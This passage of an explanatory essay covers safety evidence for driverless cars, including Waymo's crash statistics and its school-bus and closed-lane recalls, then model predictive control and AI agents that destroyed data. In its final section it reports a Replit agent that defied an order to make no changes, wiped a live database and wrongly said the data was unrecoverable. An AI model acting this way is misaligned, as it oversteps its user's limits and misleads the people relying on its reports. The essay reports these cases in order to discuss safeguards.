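| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human drivers' rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
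| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Of the three perfect records, only the one from Los Angeles is strong evidence. In Atlanta, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about two such crashes on average, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by luck.

The rule also assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. Waymo's record in these cities gives no bound for driving in snow, because the cities get hardly any snow. A software update also weakens the inference, since the earlier miles tested different software. Waymo's human benchmark across all its cities is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show a lower rate using only its own miles, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, and another release might replace it first. Waymo pools its releases to get enough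 miles, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service but can hide one bad release.

### How a driverless car predicts and chooses

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's driving software. One network combines data from cameras, lidar and radar to locate objects. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A third network uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car. A separate layer checks a path before the car drives it, similar to the safety filters described earlier. But some of the signals for this check come from the same network as the paths, so a misread scene could cause errors in both the paths and the check.

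*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model from the company that predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users together, using five seconds of past movement, the road layout and the traffic lights. At each step, the model picks a small movement for every road user, with probabilities that depend on what all of them have done so far. For example, if a predicted pedestrian steps into the road, the predicted cars can brake. Running the model repeatedly gives different possible futures. The driverless car can be one of the eight, so the same model can also propose its path.

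Baniodeh and colleagues trained their models on 447,000 hours of driving. For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model was about fifty times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. They suspect this is partly because so much driving is routine that a model needs a lot of it to learn less common situations.

Changing a system's predictions can make a previously correct decision wrong. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The rule about making way for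 buses predated the release, but the new predictions triggered it at the wrong time. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

By mid-November 2025, Waymo had updated its software to prioritize staying put for a school bus over getting out of its way. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining came afterward. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the company says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

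### Fewer crashes than people

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That amounts to about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes.

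Waymo took its own crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human crash data from police records in the same areas. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did not adjust for underreporting of crashes in which an airbag inflated, and these were also down by 82%.

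In an outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in these police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for people, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of data there. IIHS also had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily.

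Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's public freeway service began in November 2025, after the period IIHS studied, and Waymo's own human benchmark is for surface streets. Before the launch, one of Waymo's engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

### Closed lanes

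On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, which is an error in estimating the present state. It also sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is an error in scoring the alternatives. Better forecasts of how traffic would move might not have corrected either error.

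Seven such mistakes in a day also show why a fleet's miles are not fully independent trials. All the cars run much the same software, so a scene that causes an error in one car is likely to cause an error in the next.

Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and changed the software to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority. It began returning to freeways on June 25, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

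California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then paused freeway rides everywhere but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. It later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over a problem with closed lanes, and at the end of November it still had no final fix.

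A second recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. The car has to store an instruction to stop, because the instruction still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had also paused service in Georgia and Texas earlier in the year because cars were driving into flooded streets.

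These failures are compatible with the crash statistics. Waymo reports that the autumn closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes, even one that covered freeways. The incidents also do not prove that Waymo is worse than people at noticing closures, because human drivers enter closed lanes too and neither Waymo nor the regulators have given comparable rates. But a system can outperform people on average by being very reliable at common tasks, such as crossing intersections, and still misjudge a scene that most drivers would understand. The lack of collisions is not very reassuring, because even if the eleven incidents were independent, it would be consistent with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident.

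### Why prediction works well in refineries

Model predictive control has a long record in industry. Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell surveyed suppliers of the technology and counted more than 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, with oil refining the largest field. Refineries suit the method. Before switching a controller on, engineers can move each valve a little and record how temperatures and pressures respond, so the world model is based on measurements of the same plant. The plant usually takes minutes or hours to respond, which leaves time for calculation. The engineers also know in advance which quantities matter and have installed sensors for most of them.

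Feedback makes up for much of the remaining error. Suppose a controller has to heat a tank by 10°C. Its model predicts 2°C of warming for every 1% that it opens a steam valve, but the true figure is 1.6°C, so the model overestimates the effect by a quarter. The controller opens the valve by 5%, and the tank warms by only 8°C. It measures the shortfall and opens the valve by another 1%, which leaves the tank 0.4°C too cold. A third adjustment leaves it 0.08°C too cold.

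If the controller lets the tank settle between moves, this works as long as the true effect of the valve is in the predicted direction and less than twice the predicted size. Outside that range, each correction makes the error bigger. The method also requires a working thermometer and a tank that can tolerate being 2°C too cold for a while. Plants therefore have separate alarms and emergency shutdown systems for cases where gradual correction would be too slow.

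### Agents that deleted data

A software agent that deletes the wrong file can't correct the mistake gradually. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

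It is not clear whether the agent foresaw this. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty results, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards even if it made no forecast beforehand. Lemkin's public account includes no prediction from before the command. After the deletion, the agent did predict that he could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and recovered the database.

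The backup limited the harm, but restricting the agent's access would have prevented it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so an agent working on new code could not touch customers' data. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making any.

The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Because the folder did not exist, Windows instead renamed each moved file to the folder's intended name. Each file overwrote the one before it, so only the last remained.

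The agent evidently predicted, wrongly, that the folder would exist and the files would end up safely inside it. It then went from one step to the next without measuring the result, which model predictive control is designed to avoid. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the mistake. Moving one file and checking where it went would also have exposed it, and would have risked only that file. With a backup copy, the files could have been restored.

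These safeguards work even when nobody can show that the agent's forecasts are reliable. By the 3/n rule, an agent that has made 300 deletions without a mistake may still get one in a hundred wrong. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million clean deletions, whereas a backup makes mistakes less harmful from the first day. In the terms used earlier, it turns a trap into a recoverable state. But the agent must not be able to delete the backup too, and someone has to test that it can be restored.

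Confirmation is less dependable because it relies on a person's forecast instead of the agent's. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one carefully, and they can't tell from a request to "clean up old files" which files the agent has classified as old. The person can check the action if the request lists the files and shows whether copies exist.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, such as emailing a confidential document to the wrong person. A mail program can hold each message for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it, and a bank can delay a large payment. If an irreversible action cannot be delayed, the remaining option is not to let the agent take it alone.
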